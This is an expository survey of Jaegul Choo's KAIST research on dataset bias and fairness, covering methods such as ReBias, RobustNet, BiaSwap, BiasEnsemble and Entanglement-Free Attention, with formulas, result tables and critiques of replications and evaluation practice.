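# Jaegul Choo's research at KAIST on dataset bias and fairness in vision and language models

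## Choo's group and its first methods, ReBias and RobustNet

Jaegul Choo is a professor at the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. He leads the DAVIAN lab, which works on data visualization and on machine learning for images and language. Part of its research is on dataset bias, in which image classifiers learn accidental regularities in their training photographs and fail when those regularities no longer hold. When the regularity involves a person's sex or skin colour, the failure is also a fairness problem.

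Choo received his doctorate from Georgia Tech in 2013, taught at Korea University from 2015 and moved to KAIST in 2020. In March 2019, the government had picked KAIST as one of three universities to run state-funded graduate schools for AI (Jun, 2019). Debiasing is a small part of the output of Choo's group, DAVIAN Lab. In July 2026, its website listed 12 papers under trustworthy and interpretable AI, compared with 46 on generative models and 54 on language. The count is rough because the site lists "robust vision" separately.

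### Frogs, swamps and three kinds of test

Dataset bias is a strong correlation between a label and a feature that does not define the class. For example, nearly every frog in a set of training photographs might sit in a swamp. The swamp is then the bias attribute, and the frog's shape is the intrinsic attribute. A frog in a swamp is a bias-aligned example, while one in a living room is bias-conflicting.

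A classifier that has learned to recognise swamps instead of animals will still do well on test photographs from the same collection. The problem shows up on an unbiased test set, where the background is unrelated to the animal. Debiasing means training or adjusting a model so that it relies less on the bias attribute, here the background.

Choo's first method of this kind, ReBias, came out of a collaboration with researchers at the Korean internet company NAVER and appeared at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, sort the ways of testing a classifier by what changes between training and test:

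- In the in-distribution setting nothing changes. Researchers split one dataset at random, and frogs sit in swamps in both halves.
- In the cross-domain setting the surroundings themselves are new. A network trained on frogs and birds outdoors has to classify frogs and birds indoors.
- In the cross-bias setting the surroundings stay the same, and equally common, but their pairing with the labels changes. Training shows frogs in swamps and birds against the sky; the test shows frogs against the sky and birds in swamps.

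A network that relies on the background does worst in the cross-bias setting, because the background leads it to the wrong answer. ReBias addresses this setting. RobustNet followed a year later and addresses the cross-domain setting.

### ReBias: a handicapped model as a warning

Collecting the missing pictures can correct a biased dataset, but it is expensive. Another remedy is to label the bias attribute in every image and reweight the data, but nobody can list all the textures that occur in photographs. Bahng and colleagues start from the observation that it is often easier to build a model that can use little except the bias than to define the bias.

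For texture, the way to build one is to shrink the model's receptive field, the patch of the image that feeds into each of its features. A network with a very small receptive field has access to colour and fine texture but hardly to shape. In the simplest experiment the main network, *f*, has four convolutional layers with filters of 7 by 7 pixels. The handicapped network, *g*, has the same design with filters of 1 by 1, so that each of its features depends on a single pixel. Whatever *g* manages to predict, it predicts from colour. The training procedure then pushes *f* to be as independent of *g* as possible while still classifying correctly:

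$$\min_f \Big[\, L(f) + \lambda \max_g \mathrm{HSIC}(f, g) \Big]$$

Here *L* is the ordinary classification error and λ sets the weight given to independence relative to accuracy. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures how strongly the outputs of the two networks depend on each other. For each pair of images in a batch, it compares how similar their outputs from *f* are with how similar their outputs from *g* are. HSIC is large if pairs with similar outputs from *f* also tend to have similar outputs from *g*. With the kernel (the similarity function) that the method uses, HSIC is zero only when the outputs are statistically independent, so it also detects dependence that a plain correlation coefficient would miss.

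The maximum over *g* means the two networks are trained against each other. Each training step first updates *f* to lower its classification error and its HSIC with *g*. It then updates *g* to lower its own classification error and raise the HSIC, which brings *g* closer to whatever *f* still has in common with a texture-only model. Making *f* completely independent of *g* would be counterproductive, since both networks predict the same labels and a correct *f* must often agree with *g* on bias-aligned images. The result therefore depends on how λ balances classification error against HSIC.

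### What ReBias gained, and what a replication found

The main test is Biased MNIST, a version of the standard set of handwritten digits in which each digit from 0 to 9 has an assigned background colour. In training, a chosen share of the images have the assigned colour and the rest have another. In the unbiased test set, the colours are unrelated to the digits, so a network that relies only on colour scores 10%, which is chance.

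When 99.9% of the training digits had the colour assigned to their class, Bahng and colleagues measured 10.4% accuracy for ordinary training and 22.7% for ReBias. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so only about 60 were bias-conflicting, with a colour that didn't match their class. At 99.7%, accuracy was 33.4% for ordinary training and 64.2% for ReBias. These gains are large, and the correlations are far stronger than most real collections of photographs would have.

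Chakraborty and Das (2021), two students at the Università della Svizzera italiana, reran the ReBias experiments with the original code. In *RC2020 Report*, they confirmed that ReBias helps under extreme bias and found where it stops helping.

| Training digits with their own colour | Ordinary training, Bahng and colleagues | ReBias, Bahng and colleagues | Ordinary training, Chakraborty and Das | ReBias, Chakraborty and Das |
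|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.17 | 21.11 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.55 | 61.99 |
| 99.0% | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.05 | 87.61 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the unbiased Biased MNIST test, averaged over three runs.*

At 99.0%, ReBias no longer improves on ordinary training, which matches the original table. Chakraborty and Das also tested weaker correlations that the original had not tried, down to 85%, and ordinary training matched ReBias or beat it by a fraction of a point throughout. At 98%, for instance, ordinary training scored 93.60% and ReBias 93.48%. A network with about 600 bias-conflicting digits seems to learn their shapes without special treatment. Chakraborty and Das attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task, which is reasonable, since with harder images an ordinary network might need many more bias-conflicting examples before it stopped relying on the background.

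Chakraborty and Das also write, incorrectly, that their results fall within 1% of the original ones. Their figure for ordinary training at a correlation of 99.7% is 15 points above the original, which cuts the gain from ReBias at that setting from about 31 points to about 13. RUBi, a rival method that the ReBias team had adapted from visual question answering, reached 90.4% in the original but only 65.81% in the replication, both at a correlation of 99.5%.

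Chance may explain the first discrepancy. The appendix by Bahng and colleagues reports a standard deviation of 12.1 points for the 33.4% figure, so the average of three runs is imprecise. The direction of the effect holds, but its size at 99.7% is uncertain. The gap of nearly 25 points for RUBi is harder to explain. The original RUBi figure is well above both teams' ReBias results at 99.7% and the replicated ReBias result at 99.5% (75.79%). ReBias was not the best method at every level of bias on this benchmark.

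The gains were smaller on photographs. Bahng and colleagues trained on nine classes from ImageNet, using BagNet18, a network with a limited receptive field, as the handicapped model. ReBias raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9% on the ordinary test, and from 88.8% to 90.5% on a measure that averages accuracy over groups of images with similar texture. The largest gain, from 24.9% to 29.6%, was on ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that strong classifiers get wrong.

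They also tried the method on video, using a handicapped model that saw the scene and objects in each frame but not motion. Accuracy on Mimetics, a set of clips in which people mime actions out of their usual context, rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. The method thus carries over to a quite different bias, as long as someone can think of a suitable handicap.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet results at all. Their graphics card had too little memory for the original batches of 128 images, so they used batches of 16. After the first pass through the data, the gradients in the ReBias run grew without limit, and the model ended at 0% on the ordinary test. The original team confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. A batch of 16 images yields few pairs, which makes the estimate of dependence erratic. Adding up gradients over eight small batches did not help, because HSIC was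 still computed from 16 images at a time.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because their run of the handicapped model alone, which uses no HSIC term in training, also fell to 0% on the texture-group measure. Their ordinary network scored 5.89% on ImageNet-A, where the original scored 24.9%, so something else in the setup differed. The failed run is good evidence that ReBias is hard to train reliably on modest hardware, but weak evidence about whether the ImageNet gains are real.

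### RobustNet: suppressing style in street scenes

*RobustNet* addresses the cross-domain setting in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. A self-driving car needs these labels at dusk, in rain and in cities that its training images didn't cover. Domain generalization means training a model to work on data from sources that were not used in training. Most earlier methods did this by combining several source datasets. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021) wanted a method that needed only one, and presented *RobustNet* at the computer vision conference CVPR.

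RobustNet starts from the covariances between a network's features. Each layer of a convolutional network turns the image into a stack of channels, and each channel maps how strongly some pattern is present at each place. The covariance of two channels records whether they rise and fall together across the image. Earlier work on style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a given painting, had shown that these covariances encode style, such as colour and texture. A transformation called whitening removes style effectively by setting all the covariances to zero and giving every channel the same variance. But the covariances also encode content, so whitening everything can blur object boundaries and make classes harder to tell apart.

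Instance selective whitening, the core of RobustNet, tries to zero only the entries that carry style. It works as follows.

1. The network first trains for five epochs (passes through the data) with an added normalization step that brings every channel of each image to the same scale. This step avoids a conflict: without it, one part of the whitening loss would push the channels to grow while another part pushed them to shrink.
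2. Each training image *x* then goes through the network twice, once as it is and once after random changes of colour and a blur, written τ(*x*). This gives two covariance matrices.
3. For every entry of the matrix, the method computes how much the two versions differ and averages this over all *N* images. With Σ for the covariance matrix, the sensitivity of the entry for channels *i* and *j* is

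$$V_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\Sigma_{ij}(x) - \Sigma_{ij}(\tau(x))\big)^2$$

4. A clustering algorithm sorts the entries into three groups by sensitivity. The least sensitive group counts as content and stays untouched. The other two count as style.
5. For the rest of training, an extra loss term pushes the style entries towards zero. It equals the average absolute size of the masked covariance matrix, in which every content entry is zero, and it applies in three early layers, where most of the style information sits.

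All the extra work happens during training. In use, the network needed 10.43 milliseconds per image against 10.48 for the unmodified one.

To check what the entries encode, Choi and colleagues sorted street photographs by the value of the most sensitive entry, and the pictures went from bright to dark. When sorted by the least sensitive entry, they went from crowded scenes to simple ones. These results suggest that sensitivity separates lighting from scene content, though two entries out of thousands do not prove a clean separation. Images reconstructed from the whitened features also support this, because they keep the layout of the street but lose most of the lighting and colours.

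The main experiment trains a model on GTAV, about 25,000 street scenes rendered by the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and tests it on three sets of real photographs, Cityscapes (mostly German cities), BDD-100K (the United States) and Mapillary (worldwide). It also tests the model on SYNTHIA, a second synthetic set. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged.

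| Method, trained on GTAV | Cityscapes | BDD-100K | Mapillary | SYNTHIA | GTAV itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 28.95 | 25.14 | 28.18 | 26.23 | 73.45 |
| IBN-Net | 33.85 | 32.30 | 37.75 | 27.90 | 72.90 |
| Whitening every entry | 33.21 | 32.67 | 37.35 | 27.57 | 72.06 |
| Selective whitening | 36.58 | 35.20 | 40.33 | 28.30 | 72.10 |

*mIoU in per cent, from Choi and colleagues; all networks use the ResNet-50 architecture.*

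RobustNet builds on the normalization layers of IBN-Net, an older method, and these account for much of the improvement, including 4.9 of the 7.6 points gained on Cityscapes. Selective whitening adds the other 2.7. The selection matters, since whitening every entry (third row) does slightly worse on Cityscapes than IBN-Net alone. RobustNet's score on the game images themselves falls by a little over one point.

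RobustNet also raised scores when trained on Cityscapes instead, from 44.96 to 50.73 on BDD-100K and from 51.68 to 58.64 on Mapillary. With the same training data, a competing whitening method, IterNorm, beat RobustNet on GTAV by 45.73 to 45.00.

Choi and colleagues searched for the number of clusters and justify their choice of three with scores on datasets that the network is supposed never to have seen, so the headline figure is probably a little high. On GTAV alone, five clusters would have been the better choice. The effect is limited, since the method still beats IBN-Net on Cityscapes with either two clusters (35.46) or five (34.84).

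Later methods score much higher. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, count selective whitening among the "classic" approaches, which try to extract general features from the source data. Newer methods start from foundation models, very large networks pretrained on web images, and try to preserve the models' general knowledge. In the paper's comparison, selective whitening averages 38.0 over the three real datasets, and the best foundation-model method averages 68.3.

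Much of that distance comes from the networks' size and pretraining, so it is weak evidence about whitening itself. *LASA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative comparison, on the same ResNet-50 architecture. It reports 55.93 on Cityscapes after training on GTAV, against RobustNet's 36.58. The LASA network starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and scores 45.97 without the new components. About half of the gap therefore comes from the better starting point and a newer segmentation design.

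They also object to the principle, arguing that some details that vary with the domain help to tell classes apart, and that a rigid rule that suppresses whatever varies will suppress those too. Their night-time results show that colour changes and blur are far from covering real conditions. RobustNet, trained on GTAV, scores 6.32 on night-time photographs, and their own method scores only 23.70.

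### Deciding in advance what to ignore

Neither ReBias nor RobustNet needs anyone to label the bias attribute in each image, but both need a person to decide what kind of variation the network should ignore. In ReBias, a person makes this decision when designing the handicapped model. The choice of small filters assumes that the unwanted cue is colour or texture, and Chakraborty and Das point out that such filters may fail against a bias of shape or a telltale object in the background. If every frog in the training set sat on a lily pad, a network limited to tiny patches might miss the pad's outline, and the main network could then rely on it.

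In RobustNet, the decision is which image changes to use. Choi and colleagues explicitly assume that the shift between domains includes changes in colour and blurriness, and they suggest trying other photometric changes in future work. If no such change imitates a difference between domains, such as an unfamiliar road layout, the corresponding covariances stay in the content group, which the loss does not affect.

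This knowledge is easy to obtain for lighting and texture, because engineers already know that cameras and weather vary. It does not help with correlations that nobody has noticed, which BiaSwap, a later method from Choo's group, was designed to handle.

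## BiaSwap and its successors: debiasing without naming the bias

A correlation affects how a classifier learns even if nobody has noticed it. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) described this effect and used it to build a debiasing method, LfF. BiaSwap starts from their findings, which they made at KAIST but outside Choo's group.

One of their experiments used Colored MNIST, which is similar to Biased MNIST but colours the digit instead of the background. In training, 99% of the digits had the colour assigned to their class. A network trained to identify the digit scored 50.34% on the unbiased test set, compared with 96.41% when trained without the correlation. But a network trained to identify the colour, with the digit as the bias attribute, scored 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but the network relied on the bias attribute only when it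 was easier to learn than the intrinsic one.

Networks also learn easy attributes first. The error on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost nothing, while the error on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell later. An image that a network gets wrong early in training is therefore likely to be bias-conflicting, whatever the bias is.

### Exaggerating the bias

Nam and colleagues sharpened this signal with a loss function called generalized cross-entropy (GCE). Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy (CE), which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The generalized version and its gradient are

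$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{GCE} = p^{q}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}$$

The constant *q* lies between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as *q* approaches 0. The loss multiplies each image's cross-entropy gradient by *p* to the power *q*. With *q* = 0.7, the value in BiaSwap, an image at *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of that gradient and an image at *p* = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Bias-aligned images reach high probabilities first, so they dominate the rest of training and the network becomes more biased.

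LfF trains a second network alongside this biased one and gives each image *x* the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x) + \mathrm{CE}_D(x)}$$

where *B* stands for the biased network and *D* for the one that LfF is trying to debias. The weight is close to 1 when the biased network does much worse on the image than the other network. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, LfF scored 74.01%. When the biased network used ordinary cross-entropy instead, the score was 49.90%, no better than with no debiasing at all.

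The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups LfF with ReBias as "be different" supervision, because both push the final model away from a deliberately biased one. But LfF assumes only that the bias is easy to learn, while ReBias needs an architecture designed around a particular cue.

### BiaSwap step by step

LfF can only give more weight to the few bias-conflicting images that a dataset contains. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, presented a way to make new ones at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Their method first trains a classifier with generalized cross-entropy, so that it becomes strongly biased, and then gives every training image a bias score:

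$$s(x) = \big|\, \mathbb{1}[\text{prediction correct}] - \max_k p_k(x) \,\big|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigns to any class *k*. A confident correct prediction gives a score near 0, which suggests a bias-aligned image, and a confident wrong one gives a score near 1.

The threshold is the mean score over the training set, and images that score above it count as bias-conflicting. If the classifier is right with a confidence of 0.98, the image scores 0.02. An image with that score counts as bias-aligned on Colored MNIST, where the threshold was 0.0358, but as bias-conflicting on bFFHQ, a dataset of faces where the threshold was 0.008.

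Every misclassified image is above the threshold, because with ten classes the highest probability is at least 0.1, and the largest threshold Kim and colleagues report is 0.0903. The threshold therefore only determines how confident a correct prediction must be to count as bias-aligned: about 96.4% on Colored MNIST and 99.2% on bFFHQ.

Next, the method locates the bias within each image using a class activation map, which shows how much each region contributed to a classifier's prediction. Because this classifier is biased, the regions that contributed most should carry the bias attribute.

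A swapping autoencoder then makes the new images. This type of network splits an image into a code for its content, such as layout and shape, and a code for its style, and it can rebuild an image from any pair of codes. BiaSwap combines the content of a bias-aligned image with the style of a bias-conflicting one. During the autoencoder's training, a second network compares small patches of the result with patches of the image that supplied the style, which forces the two styles to match. The original autoencoder picks these patches at random, but BiaSwap picks them more often where the activation map is high, so that it mainly transfers the bias attribute. In one example, a young woman becomes a young man but keeps her sunglasses and smile.

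Finally, a new classifier trains on the original images and the swapped ones together, with an ordinary classification loss.

### Faces, actions and a weak sorting step

Kim and colleagues built bFFHQ from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits. The label is age, young (10 to 29) or old (40 to 59), and the bias attribute is gender. Of the 19,200 training images, 99% show young women or old men. The main test uses only bias-conflicting faces (young men and old women).

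They also tested on BAR, a set of action photographs that Nam and colleagues had assembled. Its training images show six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing on water, while its test images show the same actions elsewhere.

| Test images | Ordinary training | ReBias | LfF | BiaSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bFFHQ, bias-conflicting | 51.03 | 53.66 | 55.61 | 58.87 |
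| bFFHQ, bias-aligned | 98.60 | 98.09 | 59.85 | 99.13 |
| BAR, bias-conflicting | 49.59 | 39.29 | 52.13 | 52.4 |
| BAR, bias-aligned | 95.00 | 87.78 | 91.67 | 93.33 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Kim and colleagues.*

Even ordinary training taught the network something about age, since a classifier that judged age purely by gender would get every bias-conflicting face wrong, and this one got some right. BiaSwap raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces by almost eight points without losing accuracy on bias-aligned ones, where LfF lost nearly 39 points. Kim and colleagues suspect that LfF concentrates so heavily on a few images that it never learns the rest properly.

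On BAR, BiaSwap and LfF practically tied. Kim and colleagues give no spread for their figures, but the BAR score in the original LfF experiments had a standard deviation of 2.76 points, far more than the 0.3-point gap between the two methods. Kim and colleagues' result for ordinary training is similar to the 51.85% that Nam and colleagues had measured on BAR. But their scores for the rival methods are much lower than Nam and colleagues' 62.98% for LfF and 59.74% for ReBias. These differences of 11 and 20 points are larger than most of the improvements in this literature.

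Kim and colleagues also removed parts of BiaSwap to see what each contributes. When they didn't separate bias-aligned from bias-conflicting images, accuracy on bias-conflicting faces fell from 58.87% to 45.0%, because most swaps then combined two bias-aligned images. Replacing the activation map with random patches reduced accuracy to 51.2%, about the same as ordinary training. The map mattered much less on Colored MNIST (84.16% without it, 86.03% with it), probably because colour fills the whole digit, so it is hard to miss.

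The separation is unreliable on faces. Kim and colleagues report a precision of 65.5% and a recall of 70.6% on bFFHQ, but these are averages over the two groups, and the bias-aligned group is easy to sort when it makes up 99% of the images. With that composition, the averages imply that BiaSwap found about 42% of the bias-conflicting faces (recall) and that about 32% of the faces it marked as bias-conflicting were correctly marked (precision). These values also reproduce the F1 score of 67.70% in the same table. With so many sorting errors, it is surprising that the swaps helped as much as they did.

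This is difficult partly because an image can be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the bias. On BAR, the score picked out climbers against the sky, as intended, but also some divers in black-and-white photographs.

### Swapping features instead of pixels

Later in 2021, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Choo's group published a method that makes bias-conflicting examples without generating images. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) first asked whether a network needs many bias-conflicting images or varied ones.

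They trained on Colored MNIST in batches of 256. The bias-conflicting images came from a pool of either about 2,450 or about 490, and each batch held either 128 of them or 2. Accuracy was 77.97% with 2 per batch from the large pool and 67.19% with 128 per batch from the small pool. With the small pool, the same images recur so often that a network can memorise them instead of learning the digits' shapes. Variety here means the number of different images, so its benefit is unsurprising. The experiment is more useful for showing how little repetition can achieve, which matters because LfF relies on giving extra weight to the same few images.

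Bias-aligned images are plentiful and varied, and the method borrows their variety as follows.

1. Two encoders turn each image into two feature vectors, one meant for the intrinsic attribute and one for the bias attribute. Two classifiers each receive both vectors.
2. The bias branch trains with generalized cross-entropy. The intrinsic branch trains with LfF's weights, which emphasise the images that the bias branch gets wrong. Neither branch's error updates the other's encoder, which helps to keep the vectors separate.
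3. After 10,000 training steps, the method starts to shuffle the bias vectors within each batch. The shape of a red 0 might then come with the colour of a blue 1. The intrinsic classifier must still answer 0, and the bias classifier must answer 1.

The delay gives the two vectors time to separate. On Colored MNIST, swapping from the first step scored 72.29%, slightly below the 74.03% without swapping, while delayed swapping reached 81.73%. On bFFHQ, even immediate swapping raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.27%, and delayed swapping raised it to 63.87%. In the same test, LfF scored 62.2% and ordinary training scored 56.87%.

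The 63.87% is not comparable with BiaSwap's 58.87%. Lee and colleagues used a version of bFFHQ with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, half the share in the BiaSwap tests, which should make the task harder. They also used larger images, 224 pixels wide instead of 128. LfF scored 6.6 points higher in their tests than in BiaSwap's despite the smaller share of bias-conflicting images, so the setup must account for much of the gap between the two figures.

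They report two inconsistent scores for feature swapping on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each class of object usually comes with its own kind of image damage, such as blur or frost. With 1% bias-conflicting images, the score is 36.49% in the main table and 52.31% in the ablation table. The lower score is more plausible, because the method scored only 51.13% with five times as many bias-conflicting images.

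### BiasEnsemble and the bias-contrastive pair

LfF and feature swapping both depend on a biased network that fails on bias-conflicting images. But that network also trains on those images and gradually learns to classify some of them correctly. Lee, Park and colleagues addressed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022, published at AAAI 2023) with BiasEnsemble, which removes suspected bias-conflicting images from the biased network's training data. The debiased network still trains on all the images.

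To find these images, BiasEnsemble briefly trains five biased networks from different random starting points. It removes an image if at least three of them give the correct label a probability below 0.99. Using several networks helps because a bias such as gender consists of many visible cues. In one comparison on faces, one network relied mainly on the lips and another on the hairstyle.

With BiasEnsemble, LfF's accuracy on bFFHQ with 1% bias-conflicting images rose from 69.24% to 75.08%. The vote removed about three-quarters of the bias-conflicting faces and 8% of the bias-aligned ones. This filter is crude, since it removed far more bias-aligned faces than bias-conflicting ones, but the biased network can be trained without them. In the same experiments, feature swapping did worse than LfF on bFFHQ with 0.5%, 1% and 2% bias-conflicting images, and slightly better with 5%. At 0.5%, the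 share used in the NeurIPS test, feature swapping scored 62.08% and LfF 65.19%, so feature swapping's small lead in the NeurIPS test did not hold up in the group's own later tests.

Weighting an image more heavily also does not indicate which part of the image a network should use. *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (Park, Chung and colleagues, CVPR 2024) tries to supply this information. The method pairs each training image with a probable bias-conflicting image of the same class, such as an aeroplane in the sky with one on a runway. It then looks for features that occur in both images and matter more for classifying the runway image than the sky image. These are likely to be the wings and fuselage, and the method amplifies them during training.

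This bias-contrastive pair method scored 77.56% on bFFHQ at 1%, about 2.5 points above LfF with BiasEnsemble. Most of that gain does not seem to come from the guidance about where to look, since the method still scored 76.92% without the guidance loss, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell further, to 74.84%, when Park and colleagues removed the loss that trains the network directly on the bias-conflicting partner.

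### Problems with the tests

The most damaging criticism of these results comes from Choo's own group. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, whose last author is Choo, found three faults in the way researchers had tested debiasing methods:

- Most papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings or the point in training at which they measured accuracy. The papers on ReBias, LfF and feature swapping were among these.
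- The tests covered only extreme bias, with at most 5% bias-conflicting images.
- Datasets and network designs varied from paper to paper.

They reran nine methods, counting ordinary training as one, under common conditions and with up to 20% bias-conflicting images. BiaSwap was not included.

| Share of bias-conflicting images in training | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.78 | 57.26 | 64.32 | 80.32 | 92.92 |
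| ReBias | 54.52 | 63.00 | 73.56 | 84.98 | 94.44 |
| LfF | 52.52 | 60.72 | 67.48 | 69.38 | 81.36 |
| Feature swapping | 46.78 | 58.02 | 66.06 | 78.88 | 89.32 |
| BiasEnsemble | 47.94 | 63.14 | 71.96 | 73.36 | 90.48 |

*Accuracy in per cent on bias-conflicting bFFHQ faces, averaged over five runs, from Lee and colleagues.*

At 5% and 20%, ordinary training beat all three methods that don't use knowledge of the bias, even on the bias-conflicting faces they are meant to help with. The dataset was still biased at 20%, since ordinary training did about five points worse on these faces than on bias-aligned ones. At 0.5%, feature swapping and BiasEnsemble also did slightly worse than ordinary training. ReBias, with its handicap designed for colour and texture, did best at every level except 1%, where BiasEnsemble was ahead by 0.14 points.

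Results were better on other data. On Colored MNIST at 0.5%, all three methods scored around 60% or more on the unbiased test set, compared with 34.61% for ordinary training. No method was best on every dataset and at every level of bias.

The results probably differ from the earlier ones partly because of how the stopping point for training was chosen. The BiasEnsemble experiments reported each run's best accuracy on the test set, which amounts to using the test answers to choose when to stop. In those experiments, LfF with BiasEnsemble led ordinary training by about 14 points on bFFHQ at 1%. In the common comparison, which used separate validation images to choose the stopping point, BiasEnsemble's lead was about 6 points. Park and colleagues, who tested nothing above 5%, again reported the best test-set accuracy in 2024, so their 77.56% is probably too high as well.

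In the common comparison, replacing LfF's biased network with a much smaller one, which follows the idea behind ReBias, raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 60.72% to 66.56%. The small network relied more heavily on the bias, but not exclusively. It still classified 57% of the bias-conflicting validation images correctly, compared with 74% for the original network.

Lee and colleagues proposed choosing settings by the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on bias-aligned and on bias-conflicting validation images. Plain accuracy is nearly useless for this purpose. If 99% of the validation images are bias-aligned, a model that gets all of those right and no others has an accuracy of 99% but an Align-Conflict score of zero. However, computing the score requires labels for which validation images are bias-conflicting, and whoever adds them must already know what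 the bias is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the need for these labels as a limitation. A method can therefore train without any description of the bias but still depend on one when its users choose the settings.

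## Fair image generation, dataset audits and the work on language

The goal of the bFFHQ experiments was to classify age correctly, and gender was only a convenient bias attribute. In 2025, Choo's group targeted social bias directly, in text-to-image models. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee et al., 2025), published at ICCV, presents a method called Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA). Its first author, Jeonghoon Park, had worked on BiasEnsemble and the bias-contrastive pair, and describes the new work in a CV as an expansion from classifiers to "societal bias" in large generative models.

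Image generation has no single correct output, so a generator's bias lies in the mix of people it produces, for example when nearly every "doctor" is a man.

### When changing a face also changes the house

Park and colleagues gave the prompt "face of successful man with his house" to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The men in the images came from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. Two earlier correction methods, UCE and Interpret Diffusion, produced more Black and Indian men, but they also introduced another stereotype by changing the material and style of the houses, making them look poorer.

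Park and colleagues call this problem attribute entanglement. Their evidence for the poorer houses comes from sample images for a single prompt. They measured how much each method changes the background, but not whether the changes make it look poorer.

Earlier work used feature swapping to try to separate intrinsic attributes from bias attributes inside a classifier. EFA is meant to make a similar separation in a generator, so that the attribute to be balanced, such as race, changes while everything else stays the same.

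### How Entanglement-Free Attention works

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In an operation called cross-attention, the network compares each location in the unfinished picture with each word of the prompt and gives the word a weight for that location. Words with higher weights contribute more to what appears there.

EFA adds words that the user did not type. For an attribute *a*, such as "female", a small network called the attention value predictor (AP) examines the picture's features **z** and outputs extra attention values for a phrase such as "a female person":

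$$\mathrm{EFA}_a(\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\Big[\tfrac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}},\ \mathrm{AP}_a(\mathbf{z})\Big]\Big)\,[V, V_a]$$

*Q* comes from the picture, *K* and *V* come from the user's prompt, and *d* is the length of the vectors in *Q* and *K*. *V*<sub>a</sub> carries the information in the added phrase, and the square brackets join the two sets of values. Softmax turns the values at each location into weights that sum to 1, so any weight on "female" reduces the weight on the user's words. The picture stays the same where the predictor outputs a very low value.

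Training changes only the predictor and leaves Stable Diffusion alone. It works as follows.

1. Stable Diffusion generates 2,000 pictures for each attribute, from prompts such as "a female person". A segmentation model then marks the pixels that show the person, which gives a mask.
2. In one kind of training example, the network receives a noisy picture of a woman together with a prompt that matches it. The picture needs no correction, so a penalty pushes the extra attention towards zero everywhere.
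3. In the other kind, the network receives a picture of a woman with a counterfactual prompt, "a male person". It must recover the woman in spite of the prompt, and only errors inside the mask count. A second penalty discourages extra attention outside the mask.

The predictor therefore learns to intervene strongly when a prompt tends to produce images of men, as "doctor" does, and weakly when it already tends to produce images of women, as "nurse" does. It also learns to leave the background unchanged.

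When a user asks for a picture, the method picks one attribute at random, with equal probability, and adds the corresponding attention values. It needs no mask at this stage. The choice does not depend on the starting noise, so a man's race should no longer be related to the kind of house behind him. A version that handles gender, race and age together has 9.4% more parameters than the original model and takes 3.98 seconds per image instead of 3.69.

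### The deviation ratio

To measure balance, Park and colleagues use the deviation ratio (DR). For a set *A* of attributes and *N* images, of which *N*<sub>a</sub> show attribute *a*, it is

$$\mathrm{DR} = \max_{a \in A} \frac{\big|\,N_a/N - 1/|A|\,\big|}{1 - 1/|A|}$$

The ratio is 0 when all groups have equal shares and 1 when every image shows the same group. Park and colleagues generated 160 images for each occupation. If 137 of them show men, the men's share is 85.6%, which is 35.6 percentage points above an equal share. The largest possible deviation is 50 points, so the ratio is 0.71. If 85 show men, their share is 53.1% and the ratio is 0.06.

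Those two values are also the average gender ratios before and after EFA, across 36 occupations. Tossing a fair coin 160 times would also give an average ratio of about 0.06, so a method that chooses gender at random can hardly do better. For race, the average fell from 0.60 to 0.04. In a single occupation, a ratio of 0.60 means one of the four racial groups appears in 70% of the images, and 0.04 means no group is more than three percentage points away from 25%.

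| Method | Gender, DR | Gender, background PSNR | Race, DR | Race, background PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.71 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 21.10 | 0.64 | 21.47 |
| Finetuning Diffusion | 0.48 | 22.62 | 0.29 | 18.96 |
| UCE | 0.34 | 21.04 | 0.27 | 21.55 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 17.18 | 0.16 | 16.87 |
| Concept Algebra+ | 0.02 | 19.21 | 0.10 | 18.09 |
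| EFA | 0.06 | 32.52 | 0.04 | 30.93 |

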